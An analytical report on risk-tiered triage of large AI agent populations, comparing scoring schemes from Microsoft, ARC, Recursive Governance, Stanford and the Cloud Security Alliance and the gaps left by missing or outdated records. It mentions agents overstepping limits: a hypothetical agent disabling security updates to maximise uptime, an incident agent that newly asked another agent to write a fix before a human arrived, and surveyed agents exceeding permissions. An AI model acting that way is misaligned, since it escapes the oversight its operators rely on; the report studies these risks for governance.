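# Risk-tiered triage of large AI agent populations and what it misses

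## What risk-tiered triage of AI agents is and why organisations use it

Risk-tiered triage is a way to decide which of an organisation's AI agents a person should review closely. The organisation records a few facts about each agent, mainly the sensitivity of the data it can read and how far it reaches outside the organisation. It uses these facts to give each agent a score or category, and its reviewers spend most of their time on the small share of agents rated high-risk. The rest run under standing rules, often with no individual check.

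At Microsoft, for example, an employee can build an agent that answers questions from the files on a site in SharePoint, the company's document-sharing system, without any prior review. The IT department will take the agent down on request. If an agent writes to company systems and its builder wants to list it in the company-wide catalogue, it must first pass reviews for security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* explains that a simple read-only agent's access is tied to that of its builder, so the controls already in place on that person's data should contain it. An agent that can write data or take actions needs more controls.

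According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026), the number of agents had made manual review impractical by August 2026, and administrators now prioritise agents by their permissions, connectors (links to other software) and patterns of use. Stanford University separates agents that run on departmental credentials from agents that deal directly with people outside the university, and sets safeguards for each class.

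### Terms

An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a task by calling tools, reading data and acting over several steps. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber agencies list external tools, data sources, memory and a planning workflow as the parts around the model, along with the privileges that let the agent act on other systems. The agent population is every agent running in one organisation, whether registered or not, although the organisation can only sort the agents it knows about.

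A triage scheme computes an agent's tier from recorded properties called classification features. The two that matter most here are data sensitivity, which is how confidential or regulated the agent's readable data is, and external reach, which is the set of outside systems and people the agent has permission to contact or affect. Schemes usually also consider which actions the agent is permitted to take. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates data sensitivity on a scale from public data to regulated or "crown-jewel" data, and system reach on a scale from a single internal system to third-party systems.

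Schemes differ in how many tiers they have and whether the highest number means the most or least risk. Microsoft's (2026) scheme has four outcomes, from automatic approval to a high-risk exception, while Liu and colleagues use three tiers, with the riskiest agents in Tier 3. Because the numbering varies, this report calls the agents selected for close scrutiny the high tier and all others the low tier.

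A review is a person's close examination of one agent, before or after it goes into use. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes these reviews at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where Clinton is deputy head of information security. The reviewer asks what the agent reads that an attacker could have written, what it can do and under whose identity, how much damage would follow if it went wrong, and whether its actions would show up in the security logs. The most damage an agent could do with its access is called its blast radius. Clinton estimates this quickly by multiplying scope (one file or the whole organisation) by severity (an annoyance or a real incident).

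Capability is what the model inside an agent can do, regardless of what it has been asked or permitted to do. Propensity is how readily the model takes harmful or unauthorised actions when it can. The six agencies do not use the word propensity, but they give an example of it. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they cause reboots. Its permissions and capability determine whether it can do this, but whether it does so also depends on its propensity, which a list of permissions does not show.

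### How many agents there are

In November 2025, Microsoft put the number of its own agents at more than 100,000. By March 2026 it could see more than 500,000, according to its *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*. A month later its IT department also reported more than 500,000, but that figure counted enabled Microsoft 365 apps and agents together, so it is not comparable with the March figure. The fivefold rise from November to March probably reflects both growth and better counting, since the company was introducing a new registry, Agent 365, over the same period.

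Most of these agents do very little. The half-million in the March count produced about 65,000 responses a day for employees, so at most about 13% of them can have answered anybody on an average day. The total is therefore less alarming than it sounds, and deleting idle agents would probably be an easy first step. But an idle agent keeps its permissions until somebody removes them.

Smaller populations can still include thousands of agents. Microsoft (2026) reports that the IT services group Atos, which has given Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 56,000 employees, runs 19,000 agents. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced that its customers had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since the product launched in May.

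In the most quoted forecast, the advisory firm Gartner (2026) expects the average global Fortune 500 company to have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The 2025 figure is odd, because Microsoft's 100,000 agents late that year would alone bring the mean across 500 companies to 200. Gartner must be counting more narrowly, or describing a typical company and not the mean. Any three-year extrapolation from so small a number also calls for caution. There is better evidence that agents are widespread across large companies. According to Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents*, more than four in five of those companies had active agents built with its low-code tools in November 2025. An agent counts as active there if it is in production and, at least once in 28 days, somebody used it or it ran by itself.

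### The case from capacity

Suppose one review takes four hours, which may well be too low for an agent that needs separate security, privacy and accessibility checks. Reviewing 100,000 agents once would then take 400,000 hours, or about 220 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year. Reviewing only the top 2,000 would take 8,000 hours, or under five person-years.

A large company can hire five reviewers, but 220 would be a whole department, and half a million agents would require 1,100. Even Atos would need about 42 people for a year.

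The four-hour figure is debatable, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. At thirty minutes a review, 100,000 agents still take 28 person-years, and thirty minutes allows for little more than reading the agent's record, which software can do without a reviewer. The reviews also have to be repeated. Liu and colleagues tell organisations to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change, and for an agent built on a commercial model that could mean every time the supplier releases a new version.

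An organisation of this size therefore has to choose which agents to review, and there is a reasonable argument for choosing by access. The expected harm from an agent is the probability that it does something harmful multiplied by the damage if it does. If that probability is about the same for every agent, and a review reduces it by about the same proportion, then ranking agents by blast radius is the best use of limited reviewing time. The organisation can largely work out blast radius from what it already knows about permissions and data. The six agencies say that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. An agent that can read only public documents and cannot contact anyone will not leak the customer database, however badly it behaves, as long as those limits hold.

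Another advantage of triage is that it makes the shortage of reviewers explicit. If an organisation with five reviewers promises to review every agent, in practice they will approve each one with little scrutiny, and an agent that handles payroll data will get no more attention than one that looks up the canteen menu.

### The case from shadow adoption

Universal review can also lead people to bypass approval rather than wait for it. Clinton writes that refusing requests produces "shadow adoption", in which staff connect agents to company systems without telling anyone, and says it happens mostly because the approved path is slow. Gartner similarly warns that when companies block or restrict agents, employees who cannot work with the sanctioned tools go around the controls, where the risks are far greater.

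Neither source gives data on how many people do this because approval is slow, and both have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells agents and Gartner sells advice on governing them. Microsoft's figure that 29% of employees have turned to unsanctioned agents comes from a survey it commissioned of data security professionals, not employees in general, and does not measure motive. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because unapproved software was a problem in offices for decades before agents existed, and a non-programmer can now build an agent very quickly.

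If the mechanism is real, the purpose of light treatment of the low tier is to get agents on record at all. Organisations quickly approve agents that look harmless so that people don't build them out of sight. An agent built out of sight has no record, so it has no score or tier, and Clinton adds that it generally has no off switch either. Anthropic's own compliance staff, who are not engineers, built agents to handle security questionnaires and read notices from vendors on an internal platform where the security team could see them. If approval had taken six weeks, they might have built the same agents on somebody's laptop.

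Shadow adoption is a good reason to let low-tier agents start quickly, but a much weaker reason never to look at them again. Proponents tend to overlook that the argument is only against delay, which is one feature of scrutiny. An organisation could approve agents within a minute and examine them a month later, or examine only a random few, without giving staff any more reason to hide them.

### What the low tier is low on

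Neither argument shows that data sensitivity and external reach are the right criteria for sorting agents. Agents in the low tier score low on the recorded features because the organisation used those features to sort them. Whether they also pose little danger is an empirical question, and the value of triage depends on the answer.

The six agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is sensible, but an organisation that follows the advice will have nearly all its agents in the low tier, where nobody examines them individually.

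A dangerous agent can land in the low tier because its record is wrong. The agencies mention a calendar bot that has access to everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. If the builder registered it as reading one person's calendar, the scheme would score the registered access correctly but understate the bot's actual risk. The remedy is to inventory agents automatically and read their permissions from the system itself instead of from a form.

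An agent can also go unexamined because it ranks just below the cut-off. If reviewers have time for 2,000 agents, they don't examine the agent ranked 2,001st, though its record may be almost identical to that of the agent ranked 2,000th. The cut-off depends on the available reviewer hours, so it moves when the budget changes. More reviewers help, as does a score that separates agents more finely near the cut-off.

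An agent can also be dangerous in ways that no feature describes. Even when its record is accurate and the cut-off is reasonable, the danger can come from its model's capability or propensity, or from the other agents around it. Clinton reports a mild case from November 2025, when Anthropic moved an agent that helps with security incidents to a newer model without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident, before the responsible human had arrived, the agent for the first time asked a second agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production, and Clinton reports no harm. But the agent's data sensitivity, external reach and permitted actions stayed the same, so no scheme that computes a tier from those features would have changed its tier.

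Expected harm depends on how much damage an agent could do and how likely it is to do it. The features usually used for triage reflect the potential damage but hardly reflect the likelihood. If one agent could do a tenth as much damage as another but is twenty times as likely to cause harm, its expected harm is twice as high, yet a ranking by access places it lower. In the worst case, the recorded features are unrelated to which agents are dangerous, and reviewing the top 2% of agents covers about 2% of the dangerous ones, the same as random selection. Perfect records would not change that, and doubling the number of reviewers would raise the share to 4%.

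## How agents are scored and sorted into tiers

Published schemes turn an agent's record into a tier in quite different ways. Microsoft uses its scheme daily on the agents its employees build. ARC, the framework of Liu and colleagues, and the score for banks in Narayanan and Nagaraj's *Recursive Governance* are both proposals from July 2026. They were tested on invented agents, so nobody yet knows how well either one identifies the agents that go on to cause harm. Microsoft's accounts of its scheme give no figures on this either.

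### Microsoft's questions and its matrix

Microsoft's IT department uses a risk assessment and a matrix. The risk assessment, which Microsoft presented at a conference in April 2026, has six groups of questions:

- Data: how the company classifies the data, where the agent stores it and how far it reaches, and whether it includes customer content.
- Compliance: whether the agent needs a legal, privacy or regulatory review.
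- Security: how far the company trusts the publisher, how the agent logs in, and whether security staff could detect and block it.
- Identity: who owns the agent, how far its permissions reach, and whether it acts as its user or as its maker.
- Responsible AI: whether the use is sensitive or external, and whether anything about it triggers human review.
- Actions: whether the agent reads or writes, whether it acts outside the company's own Microsoft environment, and how autonomous it is.

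The answers lead to one of the four outcomes. A green agent is approved automatically, a yellow one goes live while reviewers look at it, an amber one has to wait for their approval, and a red one is a high-risk exception. Yellow is a good response to shadow adoption, since the builder does not have to wait and the agent still gets reviewed. But the slides do not give the rule for turning answers into colours, so an outsider cannot tell whether one bad answer is enough for red, or whether good answers elsewhere can make up for it.

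The matrix in Microsoft's governance guide is more explicit, and it sorts agents largely by the tool an employee used to build them. Agents from Agent Builder, a no-code tool inside the Copilot assistant, count as "knowledge-only", like those built in SharePoint, and need no review either. Copilot Studio and Foundry, meant for more technical staff, can produce agents that write to other systems. To enter the company catalogue, these custom agents go through the four catalogue reviews and a check of the environment they were built in. The matrix lists these reviews only for wide publication, so a custom agent shared with ten colleagues apparently doesn't need them, even if it can write data.

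The label "knowledge-only" is slightly misleading, because the matrix lists a code interpreter among Agent Builder's capabilities, so the model can write and run Python programs. Microsoft runs this code in an isolated environment, and it also lists restrictions on outside network access for the code interpreter in Copilot Studio. If the isolation holds, a program can analyse a spreadsheet but cannot get into the payroll system.

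The no-review rule therefore depends on the isolation and on the data permissions of the people involved. This approach has clear merit, because testing one isolated environment thoroughly is far less work for engineers than examining the several hundred thousand agents that run in it. But a flaw in the shared environment affects all of those agents together. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from the benchmarking group MLCommons, warn that such a fault would appear in every agent on a platform and in none of their individual records. They propose assessing the platform separately, which seems right for Agent Builder too.

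### ARC's twelve dimensions

Liu and colleagues publish both their scoring questions and their rule for assigning tiers. An assessor first records the agent's type, name, identifier, industry and region, then picks one of five autonomy levels, from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch. Next, the assessor scores the agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* arranges these dimensions in four groups of three.

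| Group | Dimensions | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and decisions | Autonomy; decision scope; temporal coupling (whether errors build up over time) | No real-time oversight; enterprise-wide decisions; continuous feedback loops |
| Action and reach | Action authority; system reach; blast radius | Full authority to execute transactions; third-party or cross-domain systems; enterprise-wide or public harm |
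| Persistence and control | Persistence; reversibility; control over other agents | Long-term memory; irreversible or cascading actions; command of a fleet of agents |
| Data | Data sensitivity; aggregation risk; egress paths (ways for data to leave) | Regulated or "crown-jewel" data; inference across sessions; external or multi-tool paths |

A single score of 3, or an autonomy level of L5, puts an agent in the high tier. Otherwise, the agent is medium if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and low if every score is 1. An autonomy level of L3 or L4 can also raise a borderline agent to medium.

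Under the rule as Liu and colleagues state it, an agent's highest score determines its tier, apart from the provisions on autonomy level. They say that the average helps to separate medium from low, but it cannot, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and one such score already takes the agent out of the low tier.

Low-tier agents get documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Medium-tier agents also get controls such as a kill switch, limits on the model's behaviour and closer monitoring. High-tier agents require third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and may need board approval.

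Liu and colleagues apply the rubric to seven typical agents and rate four high, three medium and none low. One of the medium agents is an autocomplete tool for programmers, whose suggestions have no effect until somebody accepts them. It scores 2 for remembering the current session and 2 for seeing internal code, although the paper elsewhere gives low as the expected tier for this kind of tool. A low-tier agent can keep no memory, even within a session, and can read only public or non-sensitive data, so probably few, if any, useful office agents would qualify.

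Another example shows how much the scores depend on who assigns them. Liu and colleagues give the transaction agent, a type that makes purchases and payments, a 1 for action authority, although in their rubric 1 is for agents that only read or advise and 3 is for full authority to execute transactions. Applying the rubric literally would probably put this agent in the high tier. The paper puts it in the medium tier, below a question-answering tool that is rated high because it may handle clinical or financial records. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and a busy employee scoring a twentieth agent is unlikely to be more careful than the people who wrote the rubric.

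### The score in Recursive Governance

Narayanan and Nagaraj want something a bank can calculate automatically for every agent in its inventory. Their score is

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I stands for impact and runs from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information gets 1, one whose recommendations go to a person with real authority gets 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation gets 10. The business owner assigns this number, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. A stands for autonomy and runs from 1 to 5. It is 1 if a person approves every action, 2 if a person may step in before the action executes, 3 if a person reads the logs daily, and 5 if no person reviews individual actions.

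T measures tool access. Each tool adds 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads from an external service, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if its changes are irreversible. T cannot exceed 20, so the highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. Agents that score 28.5 or above go in the high tier, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 in the middle tier, and the rest in the lowest.

The cap on T keeps an agent from scoring as high-risk just because it has many tools. One of the invented agents is a log indexer with 60 read-only tools, impact 2 and autonomy 1. If the bank added its tool points to impact times autonomy, the indexer would score 32 and look like one of the most dangerous agents in the bank. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that tools can never add more than 8 points, so tools alone cannot lift an agent out of the lowest tier.

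However, the cap also applies to dangerous tools. Four tools for irreversible actions, such as wire transfers and trades, are enough to reach 20, so an agent that has them gets the same T as the log indexer. The formula can rank the two correctly only if the business owner gives the agent with the dangerous tools a high impact score. In practice, the ranking therefore depends more on that judgement than on the list of tools.

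Multiplying impact by autonomy also gives great weight to human oversight. An agent with impact 9 and the maximum tool score gets 13.4, which is in the lowest tier, if a person approves each of its actions. An agent whose logs a person reads daily has autonomy 3 and can score at most 26, too low for the high tier. These scores are reasonable if the person is paying attention. Hsu and colleagues would check the approval logs and, where people click "yes" by reflex, classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. They also suggest planting harmless but incorrect proposals to see how many the reviewers catch. Without such a test, a bank could move an agent down a tier by adding an approval step that people click through without thinking.

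The tiers differ mainly in how much testing an agent gets. A high-tier agent must pass tests with malicious instructions and with extreme values for every tool, and its validators collect at least 500 samples of its written reasoning as a baseline for later monitoring. The middle tier needs 200 samples and the lowest 50, and the only behavioural test for the lowest tier is a check on the distribution of outputs. The software checks for a changed model version every hour in the high tier and every week in the lowest. So if an agent's score is too low, its review is delayed and nobody runs the tests most likely to reveal the error.

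### One agent in three schemes

Suppose an employee builds an agent that reads confidential internal files and writes and runs code to analyse them. A person can interrupt it, and it sends nothing outside the organisation.

At Microsoft, the employee could make this agent in Agent Builder without any review. If a developer made much the same agent in Foundry and published it in the catalogue as a custom agent, it would need the full set of reviews.

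ARC rates the agent medium. Confidential data scores 2, and so does a setup where a person can intervene. Running code probably also scores 2 for action authority, because it can create or modify content. The agent stays medium as long as nothing else scores 3. If the employee switched on long-term memory, the agent would move to the high tier even though it could access no new files.

None of the four tool classes in *Recursive Governance* covers code execution, so the assessor has to improvise. The strictest choice is to give the agent the maximum T of 20. With impact 3 and autonomy 3, it then scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 20 = 13.4, which is in the lowest tier. Even that score is too high, because an agent that a person can interrupt belongs at autonomy 2, and a reading tool plus a reversible writing tool would give a T of only 3. With those inputs, the agent scores 4.8.

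The result depends on the inputs. With the maximum tool score T, the agent scores exactly 15.2 at autonomy 4 and moves to the middle tier, and an impact of 5 at autonomy 3 would give it a score of 17. But the maximum tool score is hard to justify for an agent with so few tools.

All three schemes keep this agent out of the high tier, which is probably correct for most agents like it. Oddly, though, its ability to run code has little effect on the result. A list of tools normally limits what an agent can do, because each tool does one job. A code interpreter is a single entry on that list, but it lets the model do anything it knows how to program, within the limits of the environment. Two agents with identical records could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how well their models write code.

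### Averages, maximums and products

Schemes also disagree about how to combine the answers, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of questions.

Averages hide isolated bad scores. An agent that scores 3 for data sensitivity, 3 for egress paths and 1 for everything else in ARC holds the organisation's most valuable data and has a way to send it out, yet its average is 1.33. Under the 1.5 threshold alone, it would be low-risk. Liu and colleagues are right to reject that. Their decision-support example averages 1.42, but one high score for regulated data puts it in the high tier.

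Their alternative, which puts an agent in the high tier if any score is high, has the opposite fault of selecting too many agents. Suppose that each of the twelve dimensions is high for 10% of agents, and that the dimensions are independent. The share of agents with no high score is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or 28%, so the high tier contains the other 72%. An organisation with 100,000 agents would have to review 72,000 closely, which would take 160 person-years at four hours each.

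In practice, the dimensions are correlated. An agent that calls third-party services tends to score high on both system reach and egress paths, as the tool-using agent in the paper does. If all twelve dimensions rose and fell together, the high tier would contain 10% of agents. If the three dimensions within each of the four groups moved together but the groups were independent, it would contain 34%. Negative correlation can make the high tier larger. If a company forbids agents with regulated data to contact outsiders, fewer agents will be high on both counts, so more will be high on at least one.

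Liu and colleagues discuss whether their rule is too restrictive, and reply that no number of good properties should offset a bad one. This is a defensible way to decide which controls an agent needs, but it works less well for rationing reviewers' time. With twelve independent dimensions, each could be high for only about one agent in 600 if the high tier is to stay at 2% of the population. The rule also doesn't rank agents within the high tier, so it treats an agent with one 3 the same as an agent with four 3s. An obvious improvement would be to use the highest score to set the tier and the average, which ARC already calculates, to decide which agents are reviewed first.

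Stanford's *Know Your Risks* classifies a system as high-risk, without calculating a score, if it meets any of three conditions: it handles or acts on administrative, high-risk or health data, it can operate across the university's main record systems without human oversight, or it can take actions that are hard to reverse. Three triggers inflate the high-risk tier less than twelve do. If each applied independently to 10% of systems, 27% of systems would be high-risk. Owners of low-risk systems complete a checklist themselves, while high-risk systems need human oversight, a data risk assessment, an annual review and a tested kill switch.

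Stanford's tiers can overlap because the low and moderate tiers also apply to systems that meet "any" of their conditions, so one system can fit all three. Presumably the highest matching tier applies, although the page does not include this rule. If the confidential files in the example above counted as administrative data, the agent could be rated moderate or high, depending on which description its owner read first.

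The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) multiplies four factors: how much the organisation depends on the system, how autonomous it is, what its permissions allow, and how far damage could spread. The document describes a five-point scale for each factor but then uses scores from 1 to 3, which gives totals from 1 to 81. An agent that can change access policies in live systems scores 3 × 2 × 3 × 3, which the document prints as 48, though the product is 54. The document gives no numerical cut-offs for the tiers, so two organisations could calculate the same total and choose different tiers. Low-risk systems get baseline controls and may get fast approval, while high-risk ones need nearly all of the relevant controls in a catalogue of more than 240.

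The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) presents multiplication as an advantage because a small improvement in one factor lowers the whole score. This rewards builders for narrowing permissions, but it also lets one mistakenly low score offset high scores on the other three factors. If an assessor scores autonomy as 1 when it should be 3, the total falls by two thirds. In ARC, the same mistake would make no difference as long as another dimension still scored 3. The alliance sensibly advises organisations to keep the four separate scores along with the total, since systems with equal totals can be risky for different reasons.

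### Whether the schemes ask about the model

None of these schemes has a scored question about which model runs the agent or what that model can do. The table gives the result for each scheme.

| Scheme | The model in the scoring | The model elsewhere in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, risk assessment | Absent from all six groups of questions | No mention in the assessment |
| Microsoft, matrix | A row on custom models covers whether a builder can use one, and says nothing of its ability | No further question about ability |
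| Liu and colleagues | Absent from the twelve dimensions and the autonomy level | A supplement for coding assistants lists 20 capabilities, which do not count towards the tier |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | No term in the formula | The inventory records the model, its supplier and its version, and a new version suspends the agent until it passes its tests again |
| Stanford | Absent from the tier conditions | Separate advice to review agents as tools and models change |
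| Cloud Security Alliance | Absent from the four factors | Controls for medium and high tiers include adversarial tests of the model |

The four questions that Anthropic's reviewers ask leave it out as well.

The word "capability" can obscure how little these scores depend on the underlying model. In the Cloud Security Alliance's title, it refers mainly to access and autonomy. The Responsible AI Institute wants organisations to reclassify an agent when its capabilities change, but its examples are changes to action authority, tool access and data reach. If an organisation followed the broader advice in ARC and reassessed an agent after every change of model, the twelve scores would probably stay the same, because none of them depends on the model. In *Recursive Governance*, a new version does trigger new tests, but the score still determines how demanding those tests are.

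Leaving out the model is defensible for two reasons. These schemes mostly estimate the worst damage an agent could do, and permissions limit that damage whichever model the agent runs on. And if every agent in a population runs on the same model, recording its name does not help sort them. The second reason is weaker for Microsoft's more technical builders, who can choose custom models, and it does not hold for any organisation that buys agents from several suppliers.

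*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a framework from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, which is confusingly also called ARC. Assessors using it examine the language model as a component and treat code execution as a separate capability. They rate each risk from 1 to 5 for both impact and likelihood, and the organisation must address any risk that passes its thresholds on both. The framework uses "capability" to mean an action the system can take, so it still doesn't measure the model's skill directly, but assessors can use the likelihood rating to record that an agent is prone to a particular failure.

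In one worked example, a research assistant starts with 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass the thresholds and lead to 17 controls. A coding agent starts with 48 risks, of which 25 pass. At five minutes per risk, assessing the research assistant would take over three hours, about as long as the close review that triage is meant to ration. The output is also a list of controls for a single agent, so a manager with thousands of agents would still need a way to rank them.

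Recording which model an agent uses takes much less work than testing how that model behaves with a particular set of tools. Hsu and colleagues include the model and its version in an agent's identity, along with its tools, credentials and surroundings, and a model change that could alter tested behaviour normally voids the assessment. For agents on a shared platform, software could compile most of this record from settings the platform already holds. Testing requires somebody to run the agent, and Hsu and colleagues reserve it for the higher levels of their scheme.

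## Missing, mistaken and outdated records

Every scoring rule rates an agent from its completed record. Even a good rule doesn't help when the agent has no record, when its builder filled the record in wrongly, or when the record was right at approval but wrong six months later.

### Agents nobody registered

The best-known figures on unregistered agents come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals conducted in January 2026. It found that 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the previous year, while 68% reported high confidence in their view of the agents they run. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, according to the alliance's press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

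The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that the 82% had found "at least one AI agent or workflow" that security or IT staff had not known about. A company that found one forgotten script therefore counts the same as a company that found 5,000 agents. The press release's headline, that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, overstates the finding, because an agent is no longer unknown once someone has found it. The 41% who made such discoveries several times are better evidence of a continuing problem.

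The two headline figures are also consistent with each other. At least half of the respondents must have given both answers, and a security team that searches hard will probably find agents and feel confident. The survey doesn't provide the share of agents that are unregistered, which is the number that matters for triage.

A second survey suggests that even small populations are hard to list. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports on the survey, in which the research firm Enterprise Management Associates questioned 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, another security vendor. 47% could not reliably inventory all their agents, although more than 43% of the organisations ran only six to 20.

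In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 51% of respondents said unknown agents had turned up in internal automation or scripting environments, 47% in language-model platforms, and 40% each in subscription software and developers' own workflows. A registry that covers only the company's official agent builder would therefore miss several of the places where unknown agents are most likely to be found.

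Organisations also lose track of agents when they stop using them. Only 21% of organisations in that survey had a formal process for shutting agents down. Among the Cequence respondents, 30% of pilot projects had stalled or ended, and SecureWorld reports that most of these had real credentials that nobody cleaned up. An agent's record may therefore be marked "closed" while its password still works.

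### Features recorded wrongly

Builders usually describe their own agents when registering them. Microsoft, for instance, collects an agent's details when the builder submits it for publication. Builders know what they want an agent to do, but they often know only vaguely what it can access.

Data sensitivity has a further weakness, because it depends on labels that people rarely set file by file. In its slides, Microsoft advises letting a file inherit its label from the site or group that holds it, which it calls the "99% case", and using data-loss-prevention software to catch the other 1%. The 99% seems to be a rule of thumb, not a measurement. An inherited label is probably right for any single file, but an agent can read many files. If 1% of files had labels that were too low, and the errors were independent, an agent with access to 100 files would have a 63% chance of reaching at least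 one such file. The errors probably cluster, since one careless site owner can mislabel a whole site. Clustering would mean that fewer agents are affected, but each more seriously.

The gap between an agent's purpose and its access is probably the larger problem. In the Cequence survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said they limit access to the agent's task. Another 38% give broad access and review it periodically, 8% give broad access and rarely or never review it, nearly 11% give the agent all the permissions of the person who deployed it, and almost 9% have no consistent process. So at least 61% of respondents were confident even though they don't limit access to the task. Nearly half of the 94% were only "somewhat confident", though, so the contrast is less stark than the vendor suggests.

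A record is most misleading when an agent inherits its user's permissions. If a personnel manager builds an agent to summarise meeting notes and it runs with the manager's access, the description on the form, "meeting notes", will be accurate, but the agent can open every salary file in the company.

### Records that go out of date

After approval, a builder may add a connector or turn on long-term memory, and an administrator may widen the permissions of a group the agent belongs to. A supplier may replace the model, or a colleague may save a salary review in a folder that an approved agent already reads. In this last case nobody has changed the agent, so a rule that requires reassessment when an agent changes would not apply.

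Even slow changes in agents' access can make many records outdated if the records are rarely refreshed. Suppose that each month 2% of low-tier agents gain access that should move them to the high tier. If the organisation refreshes its records once a year, 22% of the tier is misplaced by the end of the year, and about 11% on average. With monthly refreshes, the misplaced share never exceeds 2%.

Most organisations are closer to the slow end. Only 34% in the Cequence survey check an agent's authorisation when it tries to act, and the rest rely on periodic reviews or on permissions they set once. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey for the vendor Zenity, reports that 53% of organisations have had agents exceed their intended permissions. That figure doesn't distinguish agents that started with too much access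 from agents that gained it later.

Microsoft's IT department wants a comprehensive, live inventory that shows who created or modified each item, and when, where and how. But in its April 2026 slides comparing present and future tools, the entry for risk detection today is "Partial blind spots". The slides present Agent 365, which went on sale a month later, and two other Microsoft security tools as the future remedy, so the admission is partly a way to promote those products. It is still notable that a company with half a million apps and agents, and a strong commercial interest in appearing to control them, could not see all of their risky behaviour. These blind spots also make outdated records harder to find, because monitoring is one of the main ways to notice that a record no longer fits.

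### A public test: the US federal inventory

Companies rarely publish their registries, but US federal agencies have to publish inventories of their AI use cases, in which each agency assigns risk labels to its own systems. Most entries are not agents, and one use case can contain several models. But as in a company registry, the owner describes the system, and the description determines how much scrutiny it gets.

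The rules in force are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It requires an annual inventory and minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, and it exempts national security systems and most research. A use is high-impact if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Safeguards should be proportionate to the risk from the "intended use", so the declared purpose matters a great deal here too.

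The latest inventory, from 2025, lists 3,611 use cases, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies labelled 445 of them (12.3%) high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

Even the total number of disclosed uses is uncertain. GovExec puts the growth since 2024 at 105%, whereas FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70%. They differ because the 2024 list first had 1,757 entries, but FedScoop later counted 2,133. About 18% of the final list was therefore missing from the first version. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting rather than any major change in use.

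Auditors have found inventories missing systems for which the high-impact label would have mattered most. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, examined the tax agency's internal inventory of 126 active use cases. The inventory lacked several contracted tools that help investigators build criminal cases, although OMB presumes several kinds of law-enforcement AI to be high-impact. It had also lacked the identity checks that the contractor ID.me runs for the agency, because the officials in charge of the contract did not know that ID.me used AI.

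The Small Business Administration (SBA) reported no high-impact uses in its first inventory, published in March 2026. In September its inspector general pointed to a pilot, missing from the inventory, for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact, while SBA managers said it was not, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. Registering the pilot would not have been enough to get it scrutinised, because its owners would have given it the lower label.

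Elsewhere, agencies have lowered risk labels more often than they have raised them. Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had lost their higher-risk label, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, while eight had gained one. Between the two inventories, the definition narrowed from AI that "significantly" influences an outcome to AI that is the principal basis for it, and agencies cited this change for more than half of the downgrades. Many of the downgrades may be correct under the new definition, but it does not change what a tool does, such as sorting threats for an FBI field office.

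Another 110 entries are labelled "presumed high-impact but determined not". Counting them all as high-impact would make the category a quarter larger. Official guidance can also change the classification of a whole class of systems at once. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports.

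Agencies have a reason to prefer the lower label, since the higher one requires testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. They had until 3 April 2026 to put these safeguards in place or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Energy relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses that month, including Copilot Studio at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which exempted them from the safeguards. The department did not explain the change, which may have been justified. But Copilot Studio is a tool for building agents, so a single label can hardly describe everything that staff might build with it.

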